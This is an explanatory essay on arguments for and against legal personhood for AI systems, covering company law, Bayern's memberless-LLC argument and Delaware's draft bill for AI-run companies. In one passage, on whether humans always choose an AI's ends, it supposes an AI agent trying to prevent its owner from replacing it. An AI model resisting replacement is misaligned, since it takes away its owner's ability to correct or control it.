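# Arguments against legal personhood for AI systems

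## What would it mean for the law to treat an AI system as a person?

A legal person is anything that a legal system treats as able to hold rights and duties of its own. Most legal systems divide the world into persons and things. A person can own property, owe money and sue, while a thing can only be the object of someone else's rights. AI systems currently count as things. Lawyers and philosophers have argued since the early 1990s about whether some AI systems should count as persons instead. In *Legal Personhood*, Kurki (2023) calls a 1992 article by the American law professor Lawrence Solum the classic of that debate.

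### Natural persons, juridical persons and things

Nearly every country recognises two kinds of legal person. A natural person is a human being, whom the law recognises as a person simply for being human. A juridical person is a non-human legal person that the law creates, such as a company, a foundation or a state. A company owns its buildings and signs contracts in its own name. It also usually has limited liability, which means its owners are not liable for its debts beyond what they put in, so an unpaid supplier must sue the company and not its shareholders.

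Being named as the defendant in a court case does not make a ship or its cargo a juridical person. *How Should the Law Treat Future AI Systems?* (Alexander, Simon and Pinard, 2025) cites an 1828 American case between the United States and 422 casks of wine. The casks acquired no rights or duties from it. Such suits let a court take control of property whose owner is absent or unknown, and the judgment then binds everyone with an interest in the property.

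Rivers are harder to classify. A New Zealand statute treats the Whanganui River as a legal person, and Chesterman (2026), in *From Slaves to Synths?*, counts it among the few truly non-human entities with that status. Alexander and colleagues argue instead that the legal person is an organisation of human beings with rights and duties concerning the river, since a parliament can create or abolish a legal person but not a river. Kurki went further in his earlier chapter, *The Legal Personhood of Artificial Intelligences* (2019). He argued that no body of water could be a legal person, whatever a legislature declared, because a river has no value for its own sake and nobody can owe it anything. The same puzzle would arise if a statute named an AI system as a person while its human guardians or owners made all the decisions.

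Legal personhood differs from moral status. Something has moral status if its interests matter morally for its own sake, whatever the law says. A company is a legal person, yet hardly anyone thinks that dissolving it wrongs the company. A dog can suffer, and welfare laws protect it, but it is still property. Enslaved people had the same moral status as everyone else even though the law denied them personhood. So proof that an AI system could suffer would not by itself make it a legal person, and a legislature could grant it personhood without anyone believing that it could suffer.

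### Personhood as a bundle

Under the traditional definition, a legal person is anyone or anything that holds any legal right or duty. Kurki, a legal philosopher at the University of Helsinki, calls this the Orthodox View and thinks it misclassifies real cases. Slaves in the American South could stand trial for crimes and appeal their convictions, and animals have protections that look very much like rights. Lawyers nonetheless class both as non-persons, and Kurki thinks they are correct.

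His alternative is the bundle theory, which treats personhood as a bundle of separate legal positions, as lawyers also do with ownership. The passive parts of the bundle require no ability to act, and a newborn child has them all. They include protection of life, liberty and body, the capacity to own property, immunity from being owned, and standing in court through a representative. The active parts are the power to run one's own affairs, for example by signing a contract without a guardian, and legal responsibility for what one does. A healthy adult normally has every part, but an entity with only some of them counts as a legal person if it has enough.

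Kurki applies the theory to delivery robots in Virginia, where a statute gives them "all the rights and responsibilities applicable to a pedestrian" on pavements. Someone who took those words literally and held the Orthodox View would have to call the robots legal persons. Kurki doubts the literal reading, since the same statute gives rights to bicycles. But even if the robots hold a few rights, they lack almost everything else in the bundle. For example, a driver who crushed one would presumably pay its owner, not the robot.

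Kurki admits that the theory draws no sharp line at which a bundle becomes large enough to make a person. That vagueness matters little in a debate about what the law should grant, because a legislature can decide on each right and duty separately. American law has in any case never had a single definition of who counts as a person, as Forrest notes in *The Ethics and Challenges of Legal Personhood for AI* (2024). The Law Commission, which advises on law reform in England and Wales, has also observed that different categories of legal person can have different bundles, according to Legal Futures' *Law Commission raises “radical” option of granting AI legal personality*.

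Two kinds of legal personhood matter most for AI. Thin personhood is the ability to own property, make contracts, and sue or be sued, which is roughly what a company has. Thick personhood adds the fundamental and political rights of human beings, such as the right to life and the vote. (Kurki instead uses "thin" and "thick" for rival definitions of personhood.) The boundary is not always clear, since companies in the United States have some constitutional rights, and a child has a right to life but cannot vote.

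Scholars disagree about whether thin personhood leads to thick personhood. Alexander and colleagues argue that no sequence of upgrades turns one into the other. The law creates corporate persons because they are convenient and can dissolve them when they stop being so, whereas it recognises human persons because of what they are and has almost no power to withdraw that recognition. *Legal Personhood and AI*, a chapter in a Cambridge handbook on private law, instead proposes a sliding scale, on which the size of the bundle depends on the relevant characteristics. If the sliding scale is more accurate, someone who fears AI voters has a reason to worry about AI bank accounts. That reason largely disappears if Alexander and colleagues are right.

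### Three settings for AI personhood

Kurki distinguishes three settings in which the question comes up, each involving different parts of the bundle. Throughout, he assumes a "strong" AI, one that can act like a human being in the relevant respects.

One way the law might come to treat an AI system as a person is by protecting it for its own sake. Kurki imagines a society that comes to believe its household robots feel pain and passes a Robot Welfare Act against gratuitous cruelty. If the belief is true, the robots now have rights, but only as animals do, and they are still not persons. They would probably become persons if nobody could own them any longer and the law protected them so strongly that trying to shut one down counted as attempted homicide.

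When the law treats an AI system as a person in order to assign responsibility, the aim is to make the system itself answer for harm. The system can pay compensation only if it owns property, but it can be punished without owning any. Kurki thinks punishment could deter even a machine that feels nothing. If a system pursues a goal and can predict that a court would disable it for committing a crime, it will avoid the crime because it could not achieve the goal once disabled. This argument depends on the system predicting the penalty correctly, and it doesn't address whether a machine could deserve punishment.

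Kurki gives most space to the remaining setting, commerce. He argues that an AI need not have any felt understanding of a contract, as long as its trading partners can rely on it to adjust its later behaviour to what it signed. Investment banks already use software that trades faster than any human could supervise. This software is legally a tool because it trades in the bank's name and with the bank's money. It would move towards personhood if it had funds separate from the bank's and if nobody could cancel its contracts afterwards, both of which are matters of degree.

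The settings overlap, since a system that must pay damages must also hold property, but the requirements for an AI differ between them. An AI that matters for its own sake could be a purely passive person, as an infant is. Any other AI could be a person only by bearing duties or exercising legal powers.

### AI systems in current law

A trained AI model consists of its weights, which are stored numbers. Anyone who has the weights can copy and run the model. An instance is one running copy of a model, and many can run at once from the same weights. An AI agent is an AI system that pursues goals by taking actions, such as buying, signing or sending, without a human approving each step. Deactivation means any way of stopping an AI system, from pausing one instance to deleting the weights.

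These facts make it hard to say what the person would be. A human being has one body, and a company has one entry in a register. If an AI agent signed a lease, the tenant might be the instance that signed it, the model with all its other instances, or a registered entity that stays the same when an operator replaces the software. Alexander and colleagues list whether the person would be the system or the instance among the open questions in the literature.

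No AI system is a legal person under current law. In 2025, Alexander and colleagues looked at accident cases, copyright and AI safety laws and found that the law treated AI systems in all three areas as objects, unable to hold rights or bear responsibility. In litigation over self-driving cars, courts have examined the conduct of the driver, the manufacturer and others in the supply chain, but never the car's. The best-known apparent exception is Sophia, a humanoid robot. Saudi Arabia announced in 2017 that it was granting Sophia citizenship, but Kurki found no clear legal effect and calls the episode a marketing stunt. Some American legislators want to settle the question in advance with exclusion laws, which forbid recognising AI systems as legal persons. Public Radio Tulsa's *Oklahoma lawmaker proposes bill to prohibit AI from reaching personhood status* (2026) lists Utah and Idaho among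 the states that have passed or considered one.

### Why anyone proposes AI personhood

The practical arguments for AI personhood concern harm and trade. A responsibility gap arises when an AI system causes harm for which no person can fairly or legally be held responsible. Existing law traces harm done by an object to its maker, owner or user. This works well when the harm is predictable. A dog's owner, for example, knows that dogs bite. It works less well when nobody could have foreseen what a system would do. With such cases in mind, the European Parliament asked the European Commission in 2017 to consider making the most sophisticated robots "electronic persons", responsible for the damage they cause. In trade, AI agents can already negotiate and buy. If an agent had its own money and legal name, the other party could sue it and collect from its funds. Lawmakers have begun to draft company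 forms along these lines. *AI In The Boardroom E5* (2026), by the law firm Fasken, describes a Delaware bill, and Lopušek's *Sme pripravení na nové virtuálne entity v našich životoch?* discusses an Argentine one.

The other case concerns what AI systems might become. If a system could feel, then treating it as mere property might wrong it, much as earlier law wronged the people it excluded. Alexander and colleagues reach a similar conclusion without relying on any claim about feeling. They expect people to want to marry robot companions, leave them money or set them free, none of which anyone can do with an object. They think rules written for objects will become incoherent as a result. They would therefore have the law recognise a restricted class of future, human-like systems in the way it recognises human beings, but they accept that classifying the systems of 2025 as objects is adequate.

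### Instrumental and inherent reasons

Simon Chesterman, a law professor at the National University of Singapore, divides such arguments into instrumental reasons, that personhood would be useful, as it is for companies, and inherent reasons, that the entity deserves it. Both types can apply within a single one of Kurki's settings. For example, someone might want an AI to hold a copyright because this would encourage investment, or because the AI made the work and is morally entitled to credit.

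Chesterman finds neither type sufficient yet. Against the instrumental type, he argues that the law can already do most of what personhood is supposed to do. Existing statutes let electronic agents make binding contracts for their users, and legislators can guard against harm by requiring traceable code, strict duties of oversight and financial security. Personhood might also widen the responsibility gap. If a self-driving car were a legal person, its manufacturer could direct the victim's claim to the car, which owns nothing.

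Recent legislation gives some support to this. The National Law Review's *U.S. AI Law* (2026) reports that since January 2026 California has barred defendants who developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing that the AI caused the harm autonomously. The rule removes one defence without making the AI a legal person. Victims must still prove the rest of their case, so it narrows the gap but does not close it. Chesterman's example of the penniless car is an argument against underfunded AI persons, and a law requiring capital or insurance would partly answer it.

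Chesterman responds to the inherent reasons for personhood by arguing that no AI system has yet given evidence of consciousness. People readily attribute feelings to machines with a face, a name or a fluent voice. Neil Richards and William Smart call this mistake the "android fallacy", and the law should not base rights on it. This argument is persuasive against anyone who infers feeling from conversation alone, but it leaves open what would count as better evidence, and Chesterman concedes that we do not understand consciousness even in ourselves. He therefore concludes, provisionally, that most legal systems could make AI systems legal persons but none has to, and that all should refrain for now.

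### The objections and their targets

Four objections recur among opponents of AI personhood, and they do not all have the same status in view.

- AI systems are nonliving things that people made, and such things are property. The main target is thick personhood, because companies are also nonliving human creations and have thin personhood already.
- New persons of this kind would unsettle the position of existing ones. As far as companies are concerned, the worry is about thin personhood, and above all about limited liability without human managers; as far as human beings are concerned, it is mostly about thick personhood and the dilution of human rights.
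- Human beings must remain free to switch AI systems off. This is an objection to thick personhood, with its right to life, although even a thin person might go to court to delay its own deactivation.
- Somebody else controls the AI system, so its decisions are not its own. Here the target is thin personhood in its active form, the power to make contracts and the duty to answer for them.

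## Does being a nonliving, human-made thing rule an AI system out?

People who object that an AI system is only a nonliving, human-made thing may mean that it is not alive, that people made it for their own purposes, or that it lacks something every person has, such as consciousness. Supporters of AI personhood often rebut one of these arguments and assume they have rebutted them all.

The argument from life is about what the law can do:

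1. Only living things can be legal persons.
2. No AI system is alive.
3. So no AI system can be a legal person.

Few people dispute that AI systems are not alive, so the first premise carries the weight.

The argument from making is about what the law owes:

1. People make AI systems to serve human purposes.
2. A thing that people make to serve their purposes has no purposes of its own.
3. A thing with no purposes of its own has no claim to be a person for its own sake.
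4. So no AI system has such a claim.

Here the weight falls on the second premise, which infers what a thing is like from how it came to exist.

The argument from lack has the same conclusion but a different route to it:

1. Only something with a certain quality, such as consciousness or intentions, has a claim to be a person for its own sake.
2. No AI system has that quality, and behaviour that suggests otherwise only simulates it.
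3. So no AI system has such a claim.

The second premise matters most. It is a factual claim, so it could be true of today's systems and false of later ones. But an AI system would remain nonliving and human-made however capable it became, so those two features appeal to anyone who wants a permanent answer.

### Nonliving things that are already legal persons

The argument from life fails because a legal person need not be alive, as companies show. A Hindu idol is a closer parallel to a machine, since it is a physical object that somebody made. In 1925 the Privy Council, then the final court of appeal for British India, held that a family's idol could sue and be sued. The relatives disagreed about where the idol should stay, and the judges wanted an independent person to speak for it in court. The idol's need for a human representative did not disqualify it. In their work on the legal position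 of artificial agents, Samir Chopra and Laurence White point out that companies and children may also have to act through somebody else.

Two other standard examples, ships and rivers, are weaker. The law professor Christopher Stone argued in 1972 that trees and rivers should have legal rights, and he counted ships among the law's "inanimate right-holders", as the literary scholar Lisa Siraganian recounts in *Tool or Colleague?* (2026). A ship can be sued, but that does not make it a legal person. The status of rivers is disputed. The lawyer John Ehrett argues in *Artificial Intelligence and Theories of Personhood* (2026), a paper for the Institute for Family Studies, a conservative American research group, that a river's "personhood" is only a legal device for making it harder to interfere with the river.

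Companies and idols give limited support to the case for AI personhood, because the law makes them legal persons for somebody else's benefit. Lawrence Solum suggested in his 1992 article that a company may be no more than a placeholder for the rights of human beings, since its shareholders lose if the government seizes its property. In its 2019 judgment on the disputed holy site at Ayodhya, the Supreme Court of India similarly explained an idol's legal personhood as a way of protecting the religious purpose for which worshippers had given property. These examples show that a legislature could make an AI system a legal person, but they do not show that refusing would wrong the system. An opponent can therefore accept them and still maintain that an artefact has no claim to be a person for its own sake.

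Being alive is not sufficient for personhood either. In the 2010s the Nonhuman Rights Project, an American animal-welfare organisation, asked New York courts to release two captive chimpanzees, Kiko and Tommy, arguing that they were legal persons. Ehrett recounts that an appeals court refused in 2017 because chimpanzees cannot bear legal duties or answer for their actions.

American judges also pay little attention to mental capacities when they decide whether an organisation is a legal person. For a 2021 article in the Houston Law Review, the law professor Nadia Banteka searched American case law from 1809 onwards for decisions about artificial entities, leaving out cases on foetuses and abortion. She found 53 decisions, ten of them from the US Supreme Court. She grouped the grounds that the judges relied on into 32 conditions and counted how often each appeared.

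The most common condition, found in 47% of the cases, was that a statute made the entity a person. The next, at 40%, was that the entity had the right to sue and be sued. In 15%, judges read personhood into a statute that did not explicitly mention the entity. Autonomy, which writers on AI often discuss, appeared in only one case (2%), and intelligence and awareness were almost absent. Some courts asked whether the entity was made up of individual human beings, as a company is but an AI system is not. Banteka concludes that the case law prevents courts from declaring AI systems persons and should also make legislators hesitate.

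Banteka's evidence supports the conclusion about courts better than the advice to legislators. If personhood usually comes from statutes, legislators could grant it to AI systems by passing a new one. She finds much of the judges' reasoning circular, because the right to sue normally results from legal personhood and so cannot explain it. Her sample also consists of entities such as companies and public bodies, which hardly anyone thinks the law should protect for their own sake, so it is weak evidence of how a court would treat an AI system that claimed such protection.

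### Purposes that come from people

Siraganian defends a version of the argument from making. She begins by arguing that the case for AI personhood contains a mistake about the "intentional stance", an idea from the American philosopher Daniel Dennett. Taking this stance means predicting a thing's behaviour by ascribing beliefs and desires to it. For example, someone playing against a chess computer does best to assume that it wants to win and will choose sensible moves. Dennett wrote in 1978 that taking the stance did not commit anyone to saying that the thing really had beliefs and desires.

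Siraganian argues that Dennett was inconsistent about the intentional stance. Sometimes he treated it as a useful pretence, and sometimes he wrote that certain computers undeniably are intentional systems because the pretence works. She thinks legal writers have repeated this ambiguity. Chopra and White, for example, hold that software should count as an intentional agent if treating it as one is the best way to interpret and predict its behaviour. Solum thought that everyday dealings with sophisticated AI might persuade judges and juries that its intentions were real. In her view, both arguments treat the way people approach a machine as a fact about the machine itself.

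Her criticism works against anyone who moves from "it helps to treat this as having intentions" to "it has intentions" without a further argument. Dennett had such an argument, because he came to hold that having beliefs is nothing more than being reliably predictable in this way. On his view, we aren't pretending when we treat such a system as having intentions. But even if he was right, having intentions in this sense is not enough for personhood. Solum noted that we treat cats as intentional systems without thinking that they have constitutional rights. Dennett himself did not want machines to be accepted as persons, and in 2023 he called for harsh penalties for companies that create "counterfeit people".

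Siraganian's own position builds on a point by the philosopher Jennifer Hornsby. It makes sense to say that a thermostat is trying to keep a room warm only because people designed it and use it to do that. Without people, the thermostat would have no purpose. An artefact therefore gets its purposes only from persons, and those purposes are no evidence that the artefact is itself a person.

Katie Evans, Scott Robbins and Joanna Bryson apply a similar idea to work in *Do We Collaborate With What We Design?* (2023). They argue that collaborators must have similar status, as agents capable of comparable intentional action or moral responsibility. An AI system does not have that status, because at least one human always chooses its ends, however much independence it has over the means. They also argue that employers will probably own and operate most workers' AI "co-workers", which makes these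 systems mainly an extension of capital, not labour. Calling such a system a colleague can hide the fact that its owner's interests may differ from those of the people who work with it.

An art project illustrates the difference between means and ends. The artists gave a shopping bot $100 a week to spend on the dark web, a hidden part of the internet, and it bought some MDMA pills and a passport. Humans decided that the bot would shop there, although none of them chose the pills.

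Other cases are less clear. Suppose an AI agent has instructions to keep a business profitable, and it starts trying to prevent its owner from replacing it, a goal nobody chose. Evans and colleagues could call this goal a means to the profit the owner wanted. But if every unexpected goal counts as a means to something a person once requested, then people always choose the ends by definition. An employee's ambitions would also count as means to the employer's ends if they grew out of the job, yet nobody would infer that the employee was not a person.

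Siraganian thinks we have to choose between two ways of seeing AI, and she quotes the philosopher Mary Midgley: "It is not possible to treat something as both a tool and a colleague." We may use a tool for whatever we like, but we have to respect a colleague's will. This is a good reason not to give AI systems thick personhood while continuing to use them as equipment. It does not count against thin personhood, since shareholders use a company as a tool for making money and its suppliers can still sue it as a person. Midgley's sentence also doesn't settle whether an AI system is a tool or a colleague.

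Siraganian argues that AI systems are tools and that our vocabulary misleads us into thinking otherwise. For example, the promoters of Ai-Da, a humanoid robot from 2019, call it an artist and describe its pictures as self-portraits. The philosopher Johanna Seibt calls this a "description problem": verbs such as "recognise" and "teach" already imply human abilities, so anyone who applies them to a robot assumes, without showing it, that the robot has those abilities. People also mistake unpredictability for autonomy, although a random event can surprise us without anyone having intended it. These warnings are sound. Siraganian's appeal to the daily failures of ChatGPT and Siri is less convincing, because that evidence weakens whenever the products improve, but Hornsby's point does not depend on it.

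### Makers and owners

Solum examined an older form of the argument from making, which concerns ownership. He imagined an AI that sues its owner under the Thirteenth Amendment to the US Constitution, which abolished slavery. He set aside rights that would mainly benefit human beings, such as free speech for AI systems that produce useful information, and asked what the AI could claim for its own sake. He then considered the objections that AI systems are not human, that they lack something essential to persons, and that they ought to be property.

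The property objection draws on the seventeenth-century philosopher John Locke, who held that people own what they produce by their labour. AI systems are products of human labour, so their makers seem entitled to own them. If some of those systems were persons, they would be slaves from the start. But parents also make their children. The royalist Robert Filmer had argued that Adam had absolute power over his children because he fathered them, and Locke replied that God, not the father, gives children life. Solum thinks we can reject Filmer's conclusion without this theology, since we believe that parents do not own their children even if they literally made them.

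AI systems, unlike children, are artificial, but Solum argues that this does not by itself make them property. He imagines scientists who build an exact duplicate of a human being from raw chemicals. Surely nobody would be entitled to own the duplicate, even though it would be artificial. He concludes that the property objection adds nothing to the debate, because whether people may own an AI system depends on whether it is a person. Current ownership therefore cannot show that it is not a person. Even if AI systems did begin as property, the law could free them, as it freed human slaves.

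The duplicate is also a problem for the argument from making in its general form. Even if its makers built it to be a soldier, it would have purposes of its own. Siraganian could reply that it would have them because it had a human mind and body, which no AI system has. That seems reasonable, but the reply depends on what the thing is like rather than on who made it or why, so the argument from making needs the argument from lack to support it.

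A more practical argument for ownership is that AI research is expensive, and companies may not build systems they cannot own. Solum accepts that this could be true, but he doubts that it would justify owning persons. If such persons could only come into existence as slaves, we might have an obligation not to create them. He also notes that the premise about human labour may become less accurate over time, since later AI systems may be partly the creative work of earlier ones.

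### Something missing

Solum discusses six things that an AI system might lack: a soul, consciousness, intentionality, feelings, interests and free will. Consciousness is the hardest for a court to avoid. A being can have rights for its own sake only if its life can go well or badly from its own point of view, and a thing with no awareness has no point of view. As far as anyone knows, only brains have produced consciousness. Solum thinks this justifies presuming that machines are not conscious, though evidence could overturn that presumption. We infer that other people are conscious from what they do and say, because we cannot observe their minds either. He adds that if consciousness comes from a process that neurons carry out, transistors might be able to carry it out too.

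In philosophy, a thought or statement has intentionality if it is about something. The philosopher John Searle argued that computers lack intentionality, using a thought experiment called the Chinese Room. A man who knows no Chinese sits in a room and answers messages in Chinese by following a rulebook. His answers are perfect, yet he understands none of them. Searle held that a computer running a program is in the same position. Ehrett similarly argues that current AI systems predict words from context without understanding what the words mean.

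Solum predicted that judges and juries would lose patience with Searle's argument once people dealt every day with machines that seemed to understand them. But a court could be persuaded and still be wrong. Saying that a system predicts words from context describes what it does, and it takes a further argument to show that nothing that works this way could understand. Neither side can settle the matter without a theory of what understanding is.

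He gives shorter answers on the other qualities:

- **Feelings.** Immanuel Kant held that all rational beings are persons, whether human or not, so emotion may not be necessary. If it is, emotion might turn out to be a process that a computer can carry out, although it might also depend on hormones and other body chemistry.
- **Interests.** People disagree deeply about what makes a life good, so no particular account of the good life can serve as the legal test. Some accounts would include knowledge and friendship, which an AI system might claim to enjoy.
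- **Free will.** Human actions have physical causes too. On the most plausible view, an action is free if it results from conscious reasoning and deliberation, and an AI system's action could in principle meet that condition.

A sceptic can reply that a simulation is not the real thing, just as a computer model of an earthquake does not shake the ground. Solum answers that a program which matched the conversation of an ordinary adult would be different, because it could take a person's place in many situations, whereas nobody can ride a simulated wave on a real surfboard. But he concedes that science might one day explain how brains produce consciousness and show that a particular machine produces only the outward signs. He thinks a court would then have good reason to reject the machine's claim. The most convincing evidence would therefore combine the right behaviour with the right internal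 processes.

This concession matters more for language models than for the machines Solum had in mind. He remarked that anyone could easily write a program to demand its freedom under the Thirteenth Amendment. A language model learns from large amounts of text in which people describe their feelings, so it would likely produce similar descriptions whether or not it felt anything. Its statements about itself are therefore weak evidence in either direction, and its internal processes matter more. A bill in Ohio would declare all AI systems "nonsentient", but enacting it would not settle whether any of them are sentient.

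Opponents can also choose a missing quality that does not depend on consciousness. Van der Rijt, Coelho Mollo and Vaassen (2025), in *AI Mimicry and Human Dignity*, argue that chatbots imitate human conversation without having the moral and rational capacities that mutual respect requires, and that people who treat a chatbot as a moral agent may offend their own dignity. The advantage of this argument is that what a system can do in its relations with others is easier to investigate than what it feels. But the claim is about current chatbots, so it does not rule out all future systems. Requiring every individual to have these capacities would also exclude newborn babies.

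None of this bears much on thin personhood. Companies are legal persons even though they have no inner life. Solum considers separately whether an AI could serve as a trustee, someone who holds and manages property for another person's benefit. He thinks the answer should depend on whether the AI can do the job, and that its inner life is irrelevant.

### Only human beings

Because babies cannot accept duties, some opponents base personhood on membership of the human species. Ehrett quotes the law professor Richard Cupp, who argues that human personhood depends on belonging to the human community, where the ability to accept duties is the norm, rather than on an assessment of each individual's intellect. A baby belongs to that community, while a chimpanzee or an AI system does not. This view gives the results that most people want, but its supporters still have to explain why an individual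 that can accept duties should be denied personhood because it belongs to no such community. Cupp's principle justifies excluding chimpanzees, which cannot accept duties, but it does not justify excluding an AI system that could.

A biblical argument is that human beings are persons because God made them in his own image, and that AI systems are not persons because God made nothing else in his image. Ehrett makes a related argument from the American tradition of natural rights. He argues that when the United States was founded, people understood a right as following from its holder's nature. On this view, human beings have a right to free speech because they speak freely by nature, and the right comes from God because God is the author of nature. A government can violate such a right but cannot abolish it. An AI system cannot have the right because it does not have a human nature.

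Company personhood is a weak objection to Ehrett's account. He considers broad constitutional rights for business corporations a modern departure from the older law, under which they had only the powers their charters gave them. He wants free-speech law to focus on human beings again. His position is therefore consistent, although people who approve of constitutional rights for companies will find it hard to accept.

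Solum objects to religious arguments on the ground that a pluralist society should justify its laws with reasons that citizens of different beliefs can all accept. He applies this objection to the claim that AI systems have no souls as well as to the claim about God's image. The legal philosopher Kent Greenawalt has defended a more permissive view, that citizens may rely on religious convictions when shared reasons cannot settle who counts as a person. AI could well be such a case. But even on its own terms, the religious argument is incomplete. It explains why human beings, made in God's image, are persons, but it needs a further premise to show that nothing else could be one. The computing pioneer Alan Turing made a similar point about souls when he replied that an omnipotent God could give one to a machine.

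Some also argue on secular grounds that only human beings can be persons. All the persons we have met have been human, so the concept of a person may be inseparable from human life. Solum replies that concepts change with experience. If people dealt every day with machines that had most human qualities but no human biology, they might start to distinguish between "person" and "human being". He concludes only that the present meaning of a word cannot decide the question in advance.

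Solum found it harder to answer someone who admits that an AI system could have every quality that matters morally, but would still refuse it rights because granting them is not in our interest. This seemed to him similar to slave owners denying rights to slaves because they were not white, or because white people would lose by it. But he acknowledged that his intuition does not refute someone who thinks morality applies only between human beings. Siraganian reads him as rejecting the comparison in the end but remaining uncomfortable. Solum's position seems less settled than that, since he keeps the intuition and admits that he cannot prove it.

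The comparison with slavery shows that some reasons for denying personhood are bad ones, including that the law currently classes something as property and that its owners would lose money if it were free. But the comparison cannot show that AI systems are persons. Slave owners had overwhelming evidence that the people they enslaved could think, suffer and love their families, while it is in dispute whether AI systems have any such inner life.

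Chopra and White, whom Siraganian quotes, make a related charge that denying personhood to autonomous artificial agents would be at best "a chauvinistic preservation of a special status for biological creatures like us". Chauvinism means favouring one's own group because of a difference that does not matter. The charge is fair against someone who would reject a machine that differed from human beings only in its material. It does not apply to someone who thinks that AI systems are not conscious, because consciousness matters whatever a being is made of. Siraganian also has a partial defence, since she distinguishes persons from the things they make and use, rather than flesh from silicon.

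She also quotes the philosopher John Haugeland, who thought that a kind of human chauvinism is built into our concept of intelligence. In his view, human beings are the only model we have, and without it "we wouldn't know what we were talking about". This explains why we judge machines by a human standard, but it is no reason to reject a machine that meets that standard.

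## Would companies run by AI unsettle the law of corporations?

Companies, which are also nonliving and human-made, are the best precedent for AI personhood. Opponents answer that the precedent depends on people. A company has no mind or body, but human beings own it, run it and answer for it, and company law relies on them constantly. A company without them might look the same in the register, but it would be a different kind of entity because the law would have no people to rely on.

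Fasken describes several ways the law relies on these people. Many legal claims depend on what a company knew or intended, which courts determine from what its people knew or intended. Managers also have personal reasons to behave well, since they can lose their jobs, their reputations or even their liberty, and most have a conscience. Directors owe the company fiduciary duties to act loyally and carefully for its benefit. Delaware, the legal home of more than two-thirds of the Fortune 500, requires every director of a corporation to be a natural person.

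The worry extends to ordinary companies because companies own and trade with one another. A supplier who signs a contract with a company usually assumes that somebody there would be in trouble if it cheated. If some companies had no such person, the supplier would have to check each one, and even that might not be enough, because an AI-run company could trade through an ordinary subsidiary. Legislators would have to rewrite the rules on knowledge, intent and duty for every company or maintain two systems of company law. On this view, owners get limited liability in exchange for the law being able to question, sue, disqualify or imprison people in the company, and a company without people would get the same protection with nobody to hold responsible.

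Removing a company's human managers is a smaller change than removing every human who is accountable for it. *Delaware wants to let AI run companies, as a test* (Quinn, 2026) describes Andon Market, a San Francisco shop that opened in April 2026 as an experiment, where an AI agent called Luna decides on stock and prices and hires the staff. A shop like that can still belong to an ordinary company with owners an injured customer can find. The objection is much stronger if the company has no human owners either.

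### Could software already control a company?

Shawn Bayern, a law professor at Florida State University, has argued since 2014 that American law may already allow a company that no person owns or runs. His argument concerns the limited liability company (LLC), whose owners are called members. The members can write most of the company's internal rules in an operating agreement, and they do not need a board of directors.

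In Bayern's method, someone forms an LLC and becomes its only member. She adopts an operating agreement that commits the company to do whatever a particular program decides, and she transfers some money to the company. Then she resigns, leaving the company with no members. The program is still not a legal person, but it now controls the LLC, which is one, and through it can in practice own property, make contracts and go to court.

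The obvious obstacle is that an LLC normally needs a member. Under a model statute that many states have adopted, an LLC dissolves after 90 consecutive days without one. Bayern reads this as a default rule that the operating agreement can override. The statute lists the rules that an operating agreement cannot change, and the 90-day rule is not on the list. For states that require a member, he suggests that the human founder form two LLCs that own each other and then leave both.

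Critics, among them the lawyer Matthew Scherer, doubt that current law allows this. The model statute defines an operating agreement as an agreement of the members, so a court could hold that it loses its force when no members remain, and the 90-day rule would then apply. This argument is not decisive, since a trust can go on following the instructions of a founder who has died. A court could also reason that legislators who left one rule off a list were not trying to create ownerless companies. That argument is harder to answer, because such companies would surprise almost everyone who voted for these statutes. In practice, somebody would have to file reports and meet a bank's requirements, although the program could hire people to do that.

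Nay and Patibanda-Sanchez (2026) repeat a more cautious version of the claim in *Delaware proposes testing the AIC, a new legal entity for agents*. John Nay runs Norm Ai, a company that encodes law for AI systems, and Charuni Patibanda-Sanchez is Delaware's Secretary of State. They refer to a 2023 essay in Science, co-written by Nay, which argues that several states have no clear legal bar to a company that an AI agent runs alone. The lack of a clear bar does not show that a court would permit such a company.

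Bayern's argument is about whether company law allows a company to continue after its human members have left. If he is right, refusing to recognise AI systems as persons would not prevent such companies, and opponents should ask legislators to amend the LLC statutes. If he is wrong, a human could still remain a member in name only and sign an operating agreement that leaves every decision to software, because company law already allows companies whose human members do nothing.

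Rhee (2024), in *Do AIs Dream of Electric Boards?*, describes a more direct route. He argues that once an AI system has self-awareness and agency, the law could make the system itself a legal person. It could then serve as a firm's director, partner or manager, whereas today it can only be property inside the firm. Delaware's proposal takes neither route.

### What the Delaware draft would create

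In 2025 a resolution tasked Delaware's AI Commission with drafting legislation to test AI agents in corporate governance, according to Delaware News, the state government's news service. The resulting draft bill, the Delaware General Assembly's *An Act to Amend Title 6 of the Delaware Code* (2026), is dated 2 June 2026. It would establish a new kind of company, the artificial intelligence company (AIC), and a regulatory sandbox, a supervised trial in which approved firms could each form an AIC.

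An AIC has one member, which owns it, and one manager, which must be an AI agent. The member can be a human being or a Delaware corporation, limited partnership, statutory trust or LLC, but not another AIC. During the trial, though, only organisations can apply, so no individual could own an AIC directly. The manager runs the business day to day and must keep a signed record of each action it takes. An AIC can pursue any lawful purpose except banking.

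Under the draft, the legal person is the company, not the AI agent. WHYY's *U.S. House Oversight Committee questions Delaware’s lack of transparency on AI-run companies* describes the agent as having a type of legal personhood and being able to own assets, but under the draft the assets belong to the AIC. The draft does count the agent as a "person" in provisions about the manager, but this does not let it own property or go to court. The operating agreement binds the agent, but only the company and the member can enforce it. Nay and Patibanda-Sanchez write that an AIC can sue at the agent's direction, but under the draft only the member can start a case in the company's name to enforce the company's rights.

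The draft also blocks Bayern's method, at least for AICs. An AIC dissolves when it has no member, and the operating agreement cannot change that rule. But an ordinary Delaware LLC can be the member, and if an LLC can exist without members, as Bayern believes, software could control the owner as well as the company. The officials who run the trial would probably notice, since every application must name a human contact and disclose the legal record of the applicant's key personnel. They might not be there to notice later, because Patibanda-Sanchez hopes to move the AIC from the trial into permanent law if it works, according to Spotlight Delaware, a local news organisation.

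### One company from application to dissolution

Suppose Tern Freight, an imaginary Delaware corporation, wants an AI agent to sell the empty space in its lorries. Tern applies to a committee with ten voting members, among them the Secretary of State, the Attorney General and the Chief Justice of the Delaware Supreme Court. The application describes the risks of the trial, lists any state rules from which Tern wants an exemption, and explains how Tern would end the trial. Tern must also swear that it has the technical and operational ability to terminate the agent. The committee normally has 30 days to decide, and nobody can appeal its decision.

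The committee approves, and Tern forms Tern Space AIC. The company's certificate of formation includes a statement of purpose that limits its business. Tern pays in enough cash to meet the capital requirement. The operating agreement must summarise the agent's structure, abilities and training. Tern can retrain or alter the agent at any time, and must amend the agreement only if the change makes the summary incorrect.

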